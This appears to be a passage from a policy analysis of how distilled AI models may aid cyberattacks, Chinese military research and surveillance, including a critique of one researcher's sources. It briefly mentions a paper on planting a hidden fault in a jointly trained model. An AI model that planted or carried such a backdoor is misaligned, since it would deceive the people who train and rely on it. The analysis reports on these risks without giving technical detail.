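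A flaw remains exploitable until someone fixes it, so repair can be a bottleneck for defenders, as review can be in software development. If a defender's model finds 1,000 flaws and engineers can fix 250 a month, fixing them all takes four months. If attackers get a comparable model after three months, 250 flaws will still be open.

This race may already have begun. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures in late October as the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize". Lambert also thought reports of overworked response teams looked like a sign that the system was working. The disclosures are hard to interpret because each one lets defenders repair a flaw but can also help attackers find it. They also don't show whether a distilled model, a closed frontier model or a person found the flaw.

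### Military research

Some users of distilled models work for armed forces. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026. In one, members of a People's Liberation Army (PLA) unit, possibly from its Rocket Force, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code. They found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the teacher's and the student's summaries.

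This is close to parity on one narrow task. A military organisation might well prefer such a model because it can run on the organisation's own computers without exposing secret code to an American company. But summarising code is also ordinary office work, and the paper doesn't show that the unit used the model in operations.

Other examples involve surveillance. Engineers at a state-owned electronics group distilled large models to run on the processors inside street cameras and identify faces in crowds. Cheung says that most of the public security research he found involved distilling Chinese models, not American ones. Those Chinese models may have learned from American models, but the benefit would then be indirect and even harder to measure.

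Cheung's evidence has some weaknesses. He cites one paper as describing a way to conceal the copying of a model, but judging by its title, it is about planting a hidden fault in a model that several parties train together. Three other references don't match the claims he cites them for, though their titles suggest he may only have put them in the wrong order. On the other hand, Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers he cites mostly describe work with models from 2023 and 2024 and probably understate what Chinese military researchers can do now.

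CNAS reports that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. This links the military to DeepSeek, which has distilled American models, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the system. DeepSeek's model might have been good enough without distillation, particularly if the system was meant to write persuasive text, which many models do well.

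Even a military user of a Chinese product may be getting answers from the teacher model rather than a distilled one. Anthropic describes a user, probably affiliated with the PLA, who gave Moonshot's Kimi surveillance footage of a person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot secretly passed the request to Claude, so any help the user got came from the teacher.
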